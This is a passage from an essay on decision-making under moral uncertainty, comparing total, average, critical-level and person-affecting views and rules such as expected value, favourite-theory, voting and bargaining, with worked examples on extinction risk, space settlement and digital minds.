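This is negative in a small population and positive once N passes about 148 million. Variable-value views are meant to capture the opposite intuition, that adding people with modest lives is good when there are few people and bad when there are many. The proof requires the exchange rate to stay fixed as N grows. If the weight on a unit of average welfare grew in proportion to population size, the average view would keep its influence.

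The total view's influence also depends on how large real populations are. Greaves and Ord assume that humanity can expect to last another million years with seven billion new people a century, or 70 trillion in all. In their extinction example, the present generation can reduce the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare. That loss is equivalent to the welfare of seven million whole lives, and the sacrifice saves 700 million lives in expectation. On the total view, the net gain is 99 times the loss that a person-affecting view counts. The sacrifice is therefore worthwhile for anyone whose credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in person-affecting views.

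The settlement case is far more lopsided. People could settle one in a million of the galaxy's planets, or about 100,000. Each settlement would last 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. To start this, people alive then would accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century. The settlements would produce as much welfare as ten million centuries of life on Earth, while the people who started them would give up a tenth of one century's worth, a ratio of 100 million to one. If there were only ten settlements and each lasted 1,000 years, the ratio would still be about 50 to one.

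Both cases assume that a unit of welfare for a living person is equally valuable on the two views, and the extinction case also assumes that humanity will last a long time. In Thorstad's constant-risk model, if the risk of extinction is 1% in every century, surviving this one secures about 100 centuries of life in expectation, and the sacrifice only breaks even on the total view. At higher risks, the sacrifice isn't worth making on the total view either. The two views then agree, so uncertainty between them doesn't affect the choice.

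The results cover only theories that assign every outcome an amount of value and can rank any two outcomes, which Greaves and Ord call a serious restriction. Even among these, a theory can counterbalance the total view if the disvalue it assigns to survival grows without limit as the future gets larger. Greaves and Ord doubt that any plausible theory they left out does this. But suffering-focused views on which suffering adds up without limit appear to qualify, because a larger future would normally contain more suffering. Someone with even a few per cent credence in such views cannot assume that the total view will decide the matter.

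### How critical levels combine

Critical-level views do not fade in large populations either, since they also add up lives. Greaves and Ord point out that credences in several of these views act like a single credence in one view, whose critical level is the weighted average of the others. Suppose someone has 40% credence in the total view (a critical level of zero) and 10% in a critical level of 5. For N people with average welfare Q, the two contributions add up to

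0.4 × Q × N + 0.1 × (Q − 5) × N = 0.5 × (Q − 1) × N

This is the same as having 50% credence in a critical level of 1. If AI led to 90 billion digital minds at welfare 4, they would add 135 billion units to expected moral value.

The combined level can rise quickly if one of the critical levels is very high. If the 10% went to a critical level of 30 instead of 5, the combined level would be 6, and the same digital minds would contribute −90 billion units, even though the total view would still have four times as much credence as its rival. Greaves and Ord think it is reasonable to assume that future people would live above any plausible combined level, but they accept that the conclusions could reverse if lives were mediocre or the combined level were very high. The assumption seems safer for our human descendants than for digital minds that companies copy cheaply to do a job.

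### Cancellation and steering

Theories that disagree about whether survival is good often agree about which surviving futures are better. In the next example, survival leads to a good or a bad future with equal probability. The two views give survival the same values as before. The table leaves out person-affecting views and nihilism because they would add almost nothing.

| View | Good future | Bad future | Survival |
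|---|---|---|---|
| Total (10%) | 2,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Opposed (9%) | 0 | −2,000,000 | −1,000,000 |
| Expected value | 200,000 | −180,000 | 10,000 |

Raising the probability of survival by one percentage point is worth only 100 units, because one view counts this as a gain and the other as a loss, and the two mostly cancel. If humanity survives, making the good future one percentage point more likely is worth 3,800 units, because both views count this as a gain of the same size and nothing cancels.

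Uncertainty about facts can have a similar effect. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) considers a future that has the same chance of being very good as of being just as bad. In that case, making human survival more likely has no value on balance, but making good lives more likely than bad ones is still an improvement.

The expected gains from steering the future can cancel out where moral theories disagree about which direction is better, but not where they agree. The theories agree that it is better to have fewer tormented minds, and usually that higher welfare is better for a given number of minds, but they disagree about adding more lives that are only modestly good. A law against creating minds that suffer therefore has much broader support across moral theories than a plan to fill the galaxy with minds.

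### Learning before deciding

If we might later learn more about which moral theory is right, it can be worth waiting before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill and colleagues measure the value of moral information as economists measure the value of a weather forecast, by subtracting the expected value of the best decision without the information from the expected value of the best decision with it. Information therefore has value only if it could change the decision, and it is worth more when more is at stake.

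One of their examples is a foundation with $10 million to spend. It could buy 100,000 years of healthy human life through malaria prevention, or move 380 million hens out of cages for about a year each. Its leader is 99% sure that the hens' conditions have no moral importance, and gives a 1% chance that improving a hen's year is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. Moving the hens is then worth 38,000 healthy human years in expectation, less than malaria prevention. But if she learned that the hens mattered, she could switch to helping them and do more good, by the equivalent of 3.7 million healthy human years. A 1% chance of that gain is worth 37,000 years, which would cost $3.7 million to buy through malaria prevention. If she had only the $10 million and had to pay for the answer out of it, she should be willing to spend up to $2.7 million to learn for certain whether the hens matter.

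The same method applies to the two people with different credences about survival. Suppose humanity could commit now to an irreversible expansion that has the same value as survival on each of the four views. For the first person, learning which view is right would be worth nothing, because no view makes expansion bad and the decision would stay the same. For the second person, committing now is worth about 10,000 units. If people first learned the truth and expanded only when it was good to do so, the expected value would be about 100,000 units, so the information is worth about 90,000, nine times as much as committing now.

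Even weak evidence about ethics can be valuable. Suppose that if either the total view or the opposed view is true, an inquiry has only a 60% chance of supporting the correct one. If people expanded only when the inquiry supported expansion, the expected value would be about 24,000 units, more than twice the value of committing now.

The value of waiting to learn more about ethics gives people who are unsure whether humanity's survival would be good a reason to prevent extinction, because extinction ends moral inquiry and closes every option. It does not give them the same reason to support rapid space settlement, which might be just as hard to undo. A permanent regime that banned moral inquiry could also destroy most of the value of waiting, even if everyone under it lived comfortably.

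The argument depends on someone using the option well. If later generations had only a 10% chance of acting on what they learned, and would otherwise expand anyway, waiting would be worth about 19,000 units instead of 100,000. If waiting gave careless or cruel people time to take control, it could be worse than committing now. Waiting also harms people who would die during the delay, and that harm counts on every view except nihilism.

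### Is it fanatical to act this way?

Letting a 1% credence overrule the other 99% may seem fanatical, and Greaves and Ord agree that some cases of this kind are absurd. A minuscule credence that it is wonderful to set cats on fire for fun should not decide what anyone does. Nor should people give their wallets to an unarmed stranger who claims to have secret powers and offers any finite reward they name, although expected value seems to require it if they give his story any credence. But people sensibly insure their homes against losses that are much less than 1% likely. Greaves and Ord think that acting on a small credence in the total view is more like buying insurance, because an honest enquirer should probably give the total view and critical-level views at least 1% credence.

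That is a good reply to worries about low credence in a theory, but the chance that an action succeeds can also be small. In the extinction case, a 1% credence in the total view and a one-in-100,000 cut in risk give a one-in-ten-million chance that the view is true and the sacrifice prevents extinction. A homeowner is far more likely than that to need insurance. The comparison with insurance therefore works better for large programmes or government decisions than for one small donation.

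The rule also has a more troubling implication, a version of the Repugnant Conclusion in which the larger population lives barely above the combined critical level. This follows from any nonzero credence in the total and critical-level views, however small. Greaves and Ord concede that this resembles the stranger's offer, and they think it may justify changing the rule for extreme cases. They see less reason to give up the rule where credences are moderate, though they do not consider doing so unreasonable.

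The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines a decision rule as fanatical if, for any certain good and any probability, however small, it ranks some large enough good at that probability above the certain good. Likewise, for any certain harm and any probability, it must rank some large enough harm at that probability as worse than the certain harm. Expected value is fanatical in this sense whenever value has no upper or lower limit.

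A simple argument supports accepting fanaticism. Suppose we can give a benefit of 1 unit to one person chosen at random from a million, or take a one-in-a-million chance of giving all of them 1.01 units. Each person has the same chance of benefiting either way, but the benefit is slightly larger under the second option, so that option gives everyone better prospects. Yet choosing it means giving up a certain benefit for a tiny chance of a very large one, and the argument works for any number of people. To reject the conclusion, we have to say that an option can be worse overall even though it gives everyone better prospects, that it matters who gets the benefit, or that "better than" is not transitive. Related arguments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Wilkinson's earlier work and with Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, start from the idea that people unaffected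 by a choice should not change how we rank its options.

The usual ways of avoiding fanaticism also have problems. If we ignore probabilities below some threshold, the answer depends on how we describe the possibilities, since we can divide a one-in-a-thousand outcome into a thousand versions at one in a million each. Small risks also add up, so someone who takes a one-in-a-million risk of disaster a million times has about a 63% chance of disaster. If we put a ceiling on value instead, then for some large enough number of lives, saving them is better than a gamble that is only 1% less likely to succeed, however many more lives the gamble would save. It is hard to see why the extra people should count for so little just because the first group was so big.

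Fanaticism has strange results of its own. Suppose a coin is tossed until it lands heads, with a prize of 2 units if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Every possible prize is finite, but the expected value is infinite, so a fanatical agent prefers the gamble to any prize it could produce. After winning, the agent would always want to trade the prize for another try, and might give up something to avoid finding out the result. Agents like this can make a series of choices that is certain to leave them worse off.

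MacAskill and colleagues argue that this is a general problem in decision theory, not a special objection to taking moral uncertainty seriously. That seems right, because someone certain of the total view would still have to decide what to do about tiny chances of enormous populations.

### When there is no expected value

Infinite values create a different problem. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who could save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure that he should, but gives 1% credence to a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. That 1% makes the lie infinitely bad in expectation. But Doug should also give some credence to a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Every option then has some chance of being infinitely right and some of being infinitely wrong, so no option has an expected value. A company deciding whether to launch a powerful AI would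 have the same problem if its leaders gave any credence both to an absolute duty not to endanger innocent people and to an absolute duty to rescue the dying. One possible solution treats such theories as ranking options without assigning amounts of value to them, which stops these theories from outweighing all the others.

Wilkinson argues that expected value can be undefined even when every possible outcome is finite. In his model, civilisation spreads to places so far apart that no disaster in one can reach the others. The more places there are, the less likely all are to die out, so the probability of extremely large futures stays substantial. If those futures might be good or bad, the good ones add infinitely much to the expected value and the bad ones subtract infinitely much, so the expected value is undefined. Even a tiny probability that this model is right leaves the calculation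 undefined. On expected value alone, no option would then be better than any other, and saving a child would be no better than doing nothing. A firm physical limit on the size and duration of civilisation would avoid the problem, but Wilkinson doubts that we know there is one.

One solution is to be averse to extreme risks, so that enormous values count for less. Wilkinson prefers to extend the rule. His method leaves out equal slices of probability at the best and worst ends, adds up the rest, and then makes the slices smaller and smaller. If the result approaches a limit, that limit is the value of the option. Where good and bad futures are symmetrical, the value is zero, and saving a child adds to it, as it should. However, the method gives up the plausible principle that if one option is better than another, it should remain better when the same third possibility is mixed into both.

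The extension also sharpens the conflict with fanaticism. If good futures are even slightly more likely than bad ones in Wilkinson's model, any increase in the chance of survival is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. A delay that shortened every living person's life by decades would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival by one in a trillion. Someone who finds that unbelievable has a reason to prefer aversion to extreme risks, or to doubt the model.

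### Stopping one theory from taking over

Some philosophers and computer scientists have tried to weigh moral theories without letting an unlikely one determine the result. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to help in only one of two rooms. A utilitarian theory with 99% credence assigns −1 to the left room and −2 to the right, so it favours the left. A duty-based theory with 1% credence assigns them −10,000 and −1,000. The expected values are about −101 for the left and −12 for the right, so the robot goes right because of the theory with 1% credence.

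Szabo and colleagues propose choosing the option with the highest median value instead, and prove that this rule is not fanatical. Under this rule, the robot would go left. For both people in the survival example, the median value of survival is 1, so neither the total view nor its opposite has any influence. But the median ignores much more than remote possibilities. If someone were 51% sure that survival is worth 1 unit and 49% sure that it is worth a million, the median would still be 1, though few people would ignore a 49% chance that survival is worth so much more.

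Their other proposal is a trimmed mean, which removes extreme values before averaging. If we remove 5% of credence from each end of the first person's range, half of the total view's credence remains and survival is worth about 56,000 units. If we remove 10% from each end, none of the total view's credence remains and survival is worth 0.75 units. We have no ethical basis for choosing one percentage over the other, yet the choice changes the value of survival by a factor of about 74,000.

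Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, keeps the averaging across theories but replaces the value each theory assigns to an option with how much the person would want that option if the theory were true. In one of his examples, a lottery winner has 40% credence in an impartial theory that assigns a value of 1,000 to giving to a malaria charity and 10 to giving to family, and 60% credence in a family-centred theory that assigns them 40 and 60. The expected values are 424 for the charity and 40 for the family. But the winner might want the options at only 60 and 50 even if the impartial theory were true. If the figures for the family-centred theory stay the same, the family then scores higher, by 56 to 48.

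This removes the swamping for anyone whose desires do not grow in step with what a theory puts at stake. Makins accepts that swamping will remain for people whose desires do, but he thinks it is less of a problem there because they are acting on what they care about. His proposal is a reasonable account of how a person with limited moral motivation can act consistently. It is less helpful to a government or company whose choices about AI could affect everyone, because the moral stakes are no smaller when its leaders would not care much about future people even if those people mattered.

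## How far does the answer depend on comparing theories?

We can add up expected moral value across theories only if the theories share a scale, and moral theories do not come with a shared scale. Our choice of scale can reverse the result. Greaves and Ord illustrate this with two possible populations.

| Population | People | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 50 | 200 |
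| B | 16 | 25 | 400 |

Suppose someone has 50% credence in the total view and 50% in the average view. If they use these numbers as they stand, B gains ½ × 200 on the total view and loses ½ × 25 on the average view, so B is better by 87.5. But we could just as well write the averages as 50 million and 25 million, much as we can give a distance in millimetres instead of kilometres. The average view would still rank every pair of outcomes in the same way, yet A would now be better by about 12.5 million. A becomes better once one unit of average welfare, on the original scale, counts for more than eight units of total welfare, and we can't work out from either theory whether it does.

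If one unit of average happiness counts the same as one unit of total happiness, the average view has almost no influence in a world of billions. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, imagines a policy that would raise the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. A person would have to be more than 99.9999999916% sure of the average view to reject the policy. Multiplying the average view's values by a large number would give it more influence, but the choice of number determines how large a population increase must be for the total view to prevail. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, assume that values are measurable and comparable across theories, and they call such assumptions "strong and debatable".

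### Ways to set a common scale

One remedy is to find something on which two theories agree and use it to match their units. Greaves and Ord's ratios for extinction and space settlement depend on matching the total view with person-affecting views in this way, using the welfare of people who already exist. The match seems natural because these theories disagree only about who counts.

Matching works less well for the total and average views. Hedden points out that they agree on how differences in value compare among one-person worlds, and also among two-person worlds. If we match their units on one-person worlds, a unit of average welfare equals one unit of total welfare. It equals two units if we match them on two-person worlds, and ten billion if we match them on worlds of ten billion people.

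This matters for the transition that adds 90 billion digital minds to ten billion humans, raising total welfare by 380 billion units and lowering average welfare by 5.2. Suppose someone gives each view 50% credence. If they match the views at the population before the transition, the fall in the average counts as 52 billion units, and the transition is worth 164 billion in expectation. If they match the views at the population of 100 billion afterwards, the fall counts as 520 billion units, and the transition is worth −70 billion in expectation. It is hard to see why either population should be the right one for matching the views.

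Ted Lockhart proposed giving every theory the same range of values, so that the best available option has the same value on every theory, and so does the worst. Hedden objects that this rules out the possibility that a choice could matter far more on one theory than on another. He imagines creating ten billion people on another planet, each less happy than the average person on Earth by only the equivalent of a hangnail. Lockhart's rule requires us to treat this choice as equally important on the total and average views, although it would hardly change average happiness.

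Equal ranges would greatly reduce the weight of AI's long-run effects. If they were applied to the two options in Greaves and Ord's extinction example, the sacrifice would be worthwhile only for someone with more credence in the total view than in person-affecting views. Before, about 1% as much credence in the total view as in person-affecting views was enough. Greaves and Ord accept that the total view may or may not prevail in realistic cases on scales of this kind.

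A more sophisticated method equalises variance, the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean. Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend it as a way to give theories with equal credence equal influence. With only two options, it gives the same verdict as equalising ranges. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) objects that equal influence ignores real differences in stakes. He imagines someone torn between Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that recommends taking it easy. Equalising variance gives bowling as much claim on this person's time as saving lives, which seems wrong if the choice is urgent according to one theory and hardly matters according to the other.

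With both methods, an absurd option can also change the choice between sensible ones. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) describe a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals count morally.

| Proposal | Value if all species count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
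| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Painful migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the grant-maker gives each theory 50% credence. Without the rat research, eradicating the disease is best whether the theories are scaled to equal ranges or equal variance. Adding the rat research makes cash transfers best under both methods. Its huge loss on the first theory widens that theory's range, so rescaling shrinks the differences the theory assigns between the other proposals. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only over serious contenders, which removes the problem here.

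Another response is to measure the spread over all possible options instead of those available. But the total view sets no limit on how good or bad an option can be, so it has no finite range. It has a variance only if we first decide how much weight each possible option gets. For these weights, Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors would use the credences a person has before any evidence. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that what a conscientious person should do now cannot depend on their past credences.

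MacAskill and colleagues favour a universal scale, on which each theory includes a claim about how much is at stake. Two people who both hold the average view, and so agree about every ranking, could still hold different theories because one thinks everything matters ten times as much. A universal scale makes comparisons between theories meaningful, but it gives us little help in making them. Baker notes that a theory and its amplified versions have the same implications and explanations, so we have only raw intuition to choose between them. If someone gave a thousandth of their credence in the average view to a version amplified a million times, that version would contribute about 1,000 times as much to the sum as the ordinary one. Greaves and Ord call such theories "hysterical" and think it reasonable to give them very low credence.

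Some philosophers would start from judgements about what to do and work back to the scale. For instance, someone might think a sacrifice for future generations becomes worthwhile at exactly 1% credence in the total view, with the rest in a rival view. They have then implicitly set the stakes on the total view at 99 times those on the rival. Stefan Riedener has proved that if such judgements are consistent in certain ways, some scale will fit them all. Hedden doubts that this helps, because he has few firm intuitions about such cases and suspects the same is true of most people. The method can still expose inconsistencies, as when someone treats 1% credence as decisive for AI safety but irrelevant for farmed animals, even though they think the same amount is at stake in both.

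### A safe future or a chance at the best one

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse show how much the scale matters for decisions about the long-run future. They consider someone with equal credence in three utilitarian views. The first sets no limits on value, the second sets an upper and a lower limit, and the third sets only an upper limit. The person can choose a safe option that will probably lead to a common-sense utopia, or an ambitious option with a large chance of the best feasible future and some chance of a dystopia. The table treats the dystopia as the worst feasible future.

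| Outcome | Value if unbounded | Value if bounded both ways | Value if bounded above only | Probability, safe option | Probability, ambitious option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 70% |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 90% | 0% |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 20% |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | 0% | 10% |

These values put extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on every view. The safe option is worth 0.05 on the unbounded view and 0.77 on each bounded view, for an average of 0.53. The ambitious option is worth 0.6 on the unbounded view and on the view bounded above and below, but −999.3 on the view bounded only above. Its average is about −333, far worse than extinction.

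Almost all of that loss comes from how a single view values the 10% chance of dystopia. If we average only the other two views, the ambitious option scores higher, at 0.6 to 0.41. With all three views included, the ambitious option would match the alternative only if the chance of dystopia fell from 10% to about one in 20,000, with the chance of extinction rising by the same amount.

MacAskill and Moorhouse then compare other scales. Under equal variance, they find the safe option only slightly better than the ambitious one. They also try matching the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above both add up suffering without limit, so it seems natural to treat a given amount as equally bad on both. The reasons for an upper limit are the same on the two bounded views, so it seems natural to set the distance from extinction to that limit equal on both. On this scale, the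 ambitious option is far better.

Applying the pairwise method to the table shows why. To make the worst future worth −10,000 on the unbounded view too, we have to multiply all that view's figures by 10,000. The best future is then worth 10,000 on that view but still only 1 on the others. The next table gives the results for the scales we can calculate from these figures. Extinction is at zero in every row, and only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

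| Difference that all views treat as equal | Safe option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Worst future to best future | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Worst future to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Pairwise matching, as described above | 167 | 1,667 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the scales in the first three rows because they depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than people had thought. On the unbounded view, this meant that the best feasible future was vastly better than they had thought. If people had still set that future's value at 1, they would have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight in choices with effects of a known size, such as how to relieve a famine. It would be absurd for a discovery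 in astronomy to make a moral theory irrelevant in that way. Equal variance avoids this only if the starting credences it relies on stay fixed after the discovery, and Gustafsson's objection applies to those credences.

Whether theories are compared by equal variance or by pairwise matching, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded view than on either bounded view. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think that unbounded views should have the most influence when every option is better than extinction. That supports giving a lot of weight to AI's long-run effects, but it does not settle whether to accept a chance of dystopia. The pairwise method is open to dispute when dystopia is possible, because someone who accepts an upper limit on the grounds that suffering matters more than utilitarians admit could deny that the first two views agree about how bad suffering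 is.

### Favourite theories and votes

The simplest rule that avoids a common scale is to follow the theory one has the most credence in. Someone with 60% credence in person-affecting views and 10% in the total view would then give no weight to AI's effects on people who might live later. Someone with 51% credence in the total view would let those effects decide nearly everything. Greaves and Ord object that a person who divides their credence among many theories might have only 10% in their favourite, and could then choose an option they are 90% sure is much worse.

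The rule also depends on how we count theories. Suppose someone has 40% credence in the total view and 35% in a person-affecting view, so they follow the total view. If the 40% is split evenly between a version on which welfare is pleasure and one on which it is getting what one wants, the person-affecting view becomes the favourite. Gustafsson answers that we should count two versions as one theory if we are certain they will never disagree about a choice we face. But these two versions could easily disagree about which digital minds to create. They would then count as separate theories, and the person would follow the person-affecting view even in a decision about extinction where the two versions agree.

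Gustafsson once defended the favourite-theory rule and now rejects it for a different reason. Suppose someone is split evenly between two theories and knows that a new argument will soon raise their credence in one of them to 60%. They will then choose between a compromise worth 4 on both theories and an option worth 5 on the newly favoured theory but 1 on the other. Under the rule, they would choose the second option whichever theory the argument favours. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will favour it, so following the rule has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4, on that theory. The same is true of the second theory, whereas always choosing the compromise would be worth 4 on both.

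He shows that equal ranges, equal variance and a common voting rule lead to the same mistake when applied only to the options available at the time. This is a strong objection because it does not assume that we can compare the two theories. Each theory, taken alone, implies that the person is following the worse plan.

Under the Borda voting rule, an option's score on a theory is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it. We multiply each score by our credence in the theory and add up the results. MacAskill and colleagues recommend different rules for different kinds of theory, and they discuss using voting for theories that only rank options. Voting suits such theories, but it ignores how much better one option is than another, which is what makes the future seem so important on the total view. A future with 10²⁴ lives counts for no more than one with a single extra life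 if both have the same place in the ranking.

Under Borda voting, people can also make their preferred option win by adding one that nobody should choose. Suppose a donor has 40% credence in the total view, which favours AI safety over bednets, and 60% in a person-affecting view, which favours bednets. Bednets win if these are the only options. Suppose the donor then considers a space settlement project, which ranks between the two on the total view and last on the person-affecting view. AI safety now scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, while bednets score 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × 2 = 0.4. Adding the project makes AI safety win, even though both theories rank the project below AI safety.

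### Parliaments and bargains

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a suggestion by Nick Bostrom and others to imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates can debate and bargain as well as vote. The total view's delegates might concede many other issues in return for more work on AI safety. How much they could get depends on the parliament's procedures, which the basic idea doesn't specify.

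Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a tool that lets users set up such a parliament and divide money among charitable projects. The delegates represent worldviews, which include attitudes to risk as well as moral theories. In Rethink Priorities' *AMA* (2024), Hayley Clatterbuck said it was striking how much the method of combining the delegates' views changed the recommendations. In a later version about animal charities, shrimp won when the parliament had to choose a single group by Borda or ranked-choice voting, but Rethink Priorities warned that the results rest on contentious assumptions. People who use a parliament therefore still have to choose a method, though they can see what each one implies.

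Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the bargaining precise. Let u be an option's value on a theory, d the value on that theory if the delegates fail to agree, and p one's credence in the theory. For each option, we multiply together the terms

(u − d)ᵖ

for all the theories, and choose the option with the highest product. Changing a theory's units multiplies every option's product by the same number, so the choice stays the same. Dividing a theory into two identical versions makes no difference either, which is an advantage over the favourite-theory rule.

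Suppose a donor has 10% credence in the total view and 90% in a person-affecting view, and each extra dollar does equal good on the theory that favours it. If each theory would get nothing without an agreement, the best bargain gives 10% of the money to reducing extinction risk and 90% to people alive now. Maximising expected value would usually give everything to one cause. Many donors like to split their money, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that their bargaining rule rates the split and a lottery with a 10% chance of sending all the money to reducing extinction risk as equally good. Most of these donors would not accept the lottery as a substitute.

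The lottery is more troubling when the decision is indivisible, such as whether a company should launch a superintelligence. If the company has only two options, and disagreement would leave each theory with the option it ranks lower, then under the rule the company should decide by a lottery weighted by credence, though few people would want chance to settle whether to risk everyone's life.

Bargaining works better when it covers several choices at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give a million dollars to reducing extinction risk or to helping homeless people. She has equal credence in utilitarianism, on which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters far more. If she treats the choices as one decision, the bargain is to refuse to kill and to fund work on extinction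 risk, but if she treats them as two, the bargain for each is a coin flip. This dependence on how choices are grouped is a serious weakness of bargaining, since there is no single correct way to divide life into decisions.

The result also depends on what happens if bargaining fails, and it isn't obvious what failure means when one person is weighing the theories. If it means that the donor in the earlier example gives everything to people alive now, the person-affecting delegates have nothing to gain from a deal, so no money goes to reducing extinction risk. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse than at least one version of maximising expected value.

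A related approach avoids some of this by giving each theory its own share of the person's resources. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores a version where the shares match one's credences and the theories' representatives then bargain. The Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a donor torn between global health and future generations, who might give 60% of the money to global health. On such views, AI's long-run effects get a share of the budget that doesn't grow with the number of future lives. Rethink Priorities notes that the final division need not match the credences. One reason is that two sides might trade, pooling their money in a project that each considers nearly as good as its favourite. This rule is workable for a donor but gives little guidance to a government that must permit or ban a technology.

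### Rules inside AI systems

Some researchers are building rules like these into AI systems. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that ranks moral theories by priority. In its example, stealing insulin is best on a utilitarian theory and waiting is best on an absolutist one, and the planner follows whichever theory ranks higher. If person-affecting views came first in such a system, effects on later generations could only break ties.

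*MET* (2026) instead asks a language model to select the rules that suit a situation. The rules include committing to one framework, picking the most probable answer, maximising expected value, and choosing the least harmful outcome. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's case, the safe option is the most probable answer, since two of the three views favour it, and it also avoids the worst outcome. But maximising expected value with pairwise matching favours the ambitious option, so an AI system's choice of rule could matter as much as its credences in moral theories.

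### Should moral uncertainty guide action at all?

Hedden thinks we may not need any of these rules. On his view, what people ought to do can depend on their uncertainty about ordinary facts, such as whether some pills are painkillers or poison, but not on their uncertainty about basic moral truths. Someone with 10% credence in the total view should therefore give AI's long-run effects whatever weight the true theory gives them, regardless of that credence.

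Hedden gives several reasons for treating moral uncertainty differently from factual uncertainty. A person may have no way of finding out what the pills are, but if we can discover moral truths by reasoning alone, they are in principle available to everyone. Not knowing that the pills are poisonous usually excuses someone who hands them over, whereas it is controversial whether moral ignorance excuses anyone. Hedden also suspects that hedging between moral theories involves an unhealthy concern with avoiding wrongdoing, when a good person would care directly about honesty, justice or people's welfare.

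The last reason seems weak in the case of AI. Someone who pays to reduce extinction risk because future people might matter may be concerned about those people, not about keeping a clean moral record. The first reason is also less reassuring than it sounds, since philosophers have studied population ethics for decades and have mainly proved that every theory has a serious drawback. Hedden accepts that uncertain people often have good reason to keep deliberating, but some decisions about AI must be made before they can finish. Greaves and Ord call the advice to follow the true theory "singularly unhelpful" for people who do not know which one it is.

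Hedden's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that many theories do not fit into a sum, whatever scale we use. Suppose someone is nearly certain that giving to charity is admirable but optional, and has a tiny credence in a mildly selfish theory on which keeping the money is slightly better. If we give the two acts equal value on the first theory, the selfish theory determines the result, and the person ought to keep the money. If we give charity a higher value, we turn an optional act into a duty. The same difficulty would arise for anyone who thinks working to protect future generations is admirable but not required.

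Even someone who accepts Hedden's view must deal with uncertainty about whether AI systems have welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini distinguish doubt about what is permissible from doubt about whether an act harms a welfare subject. They recommend extreme caution, and think it would be wrong to lower an AI system's wellbeing without a compensating benefit. Hedden can let doubt about how the system works guide action, because it resembles the doubt about the pills. Doubt about whether satisfying a desire is good for a being that feels nothing looks more like the moral uncertainty that he would not let guide action.
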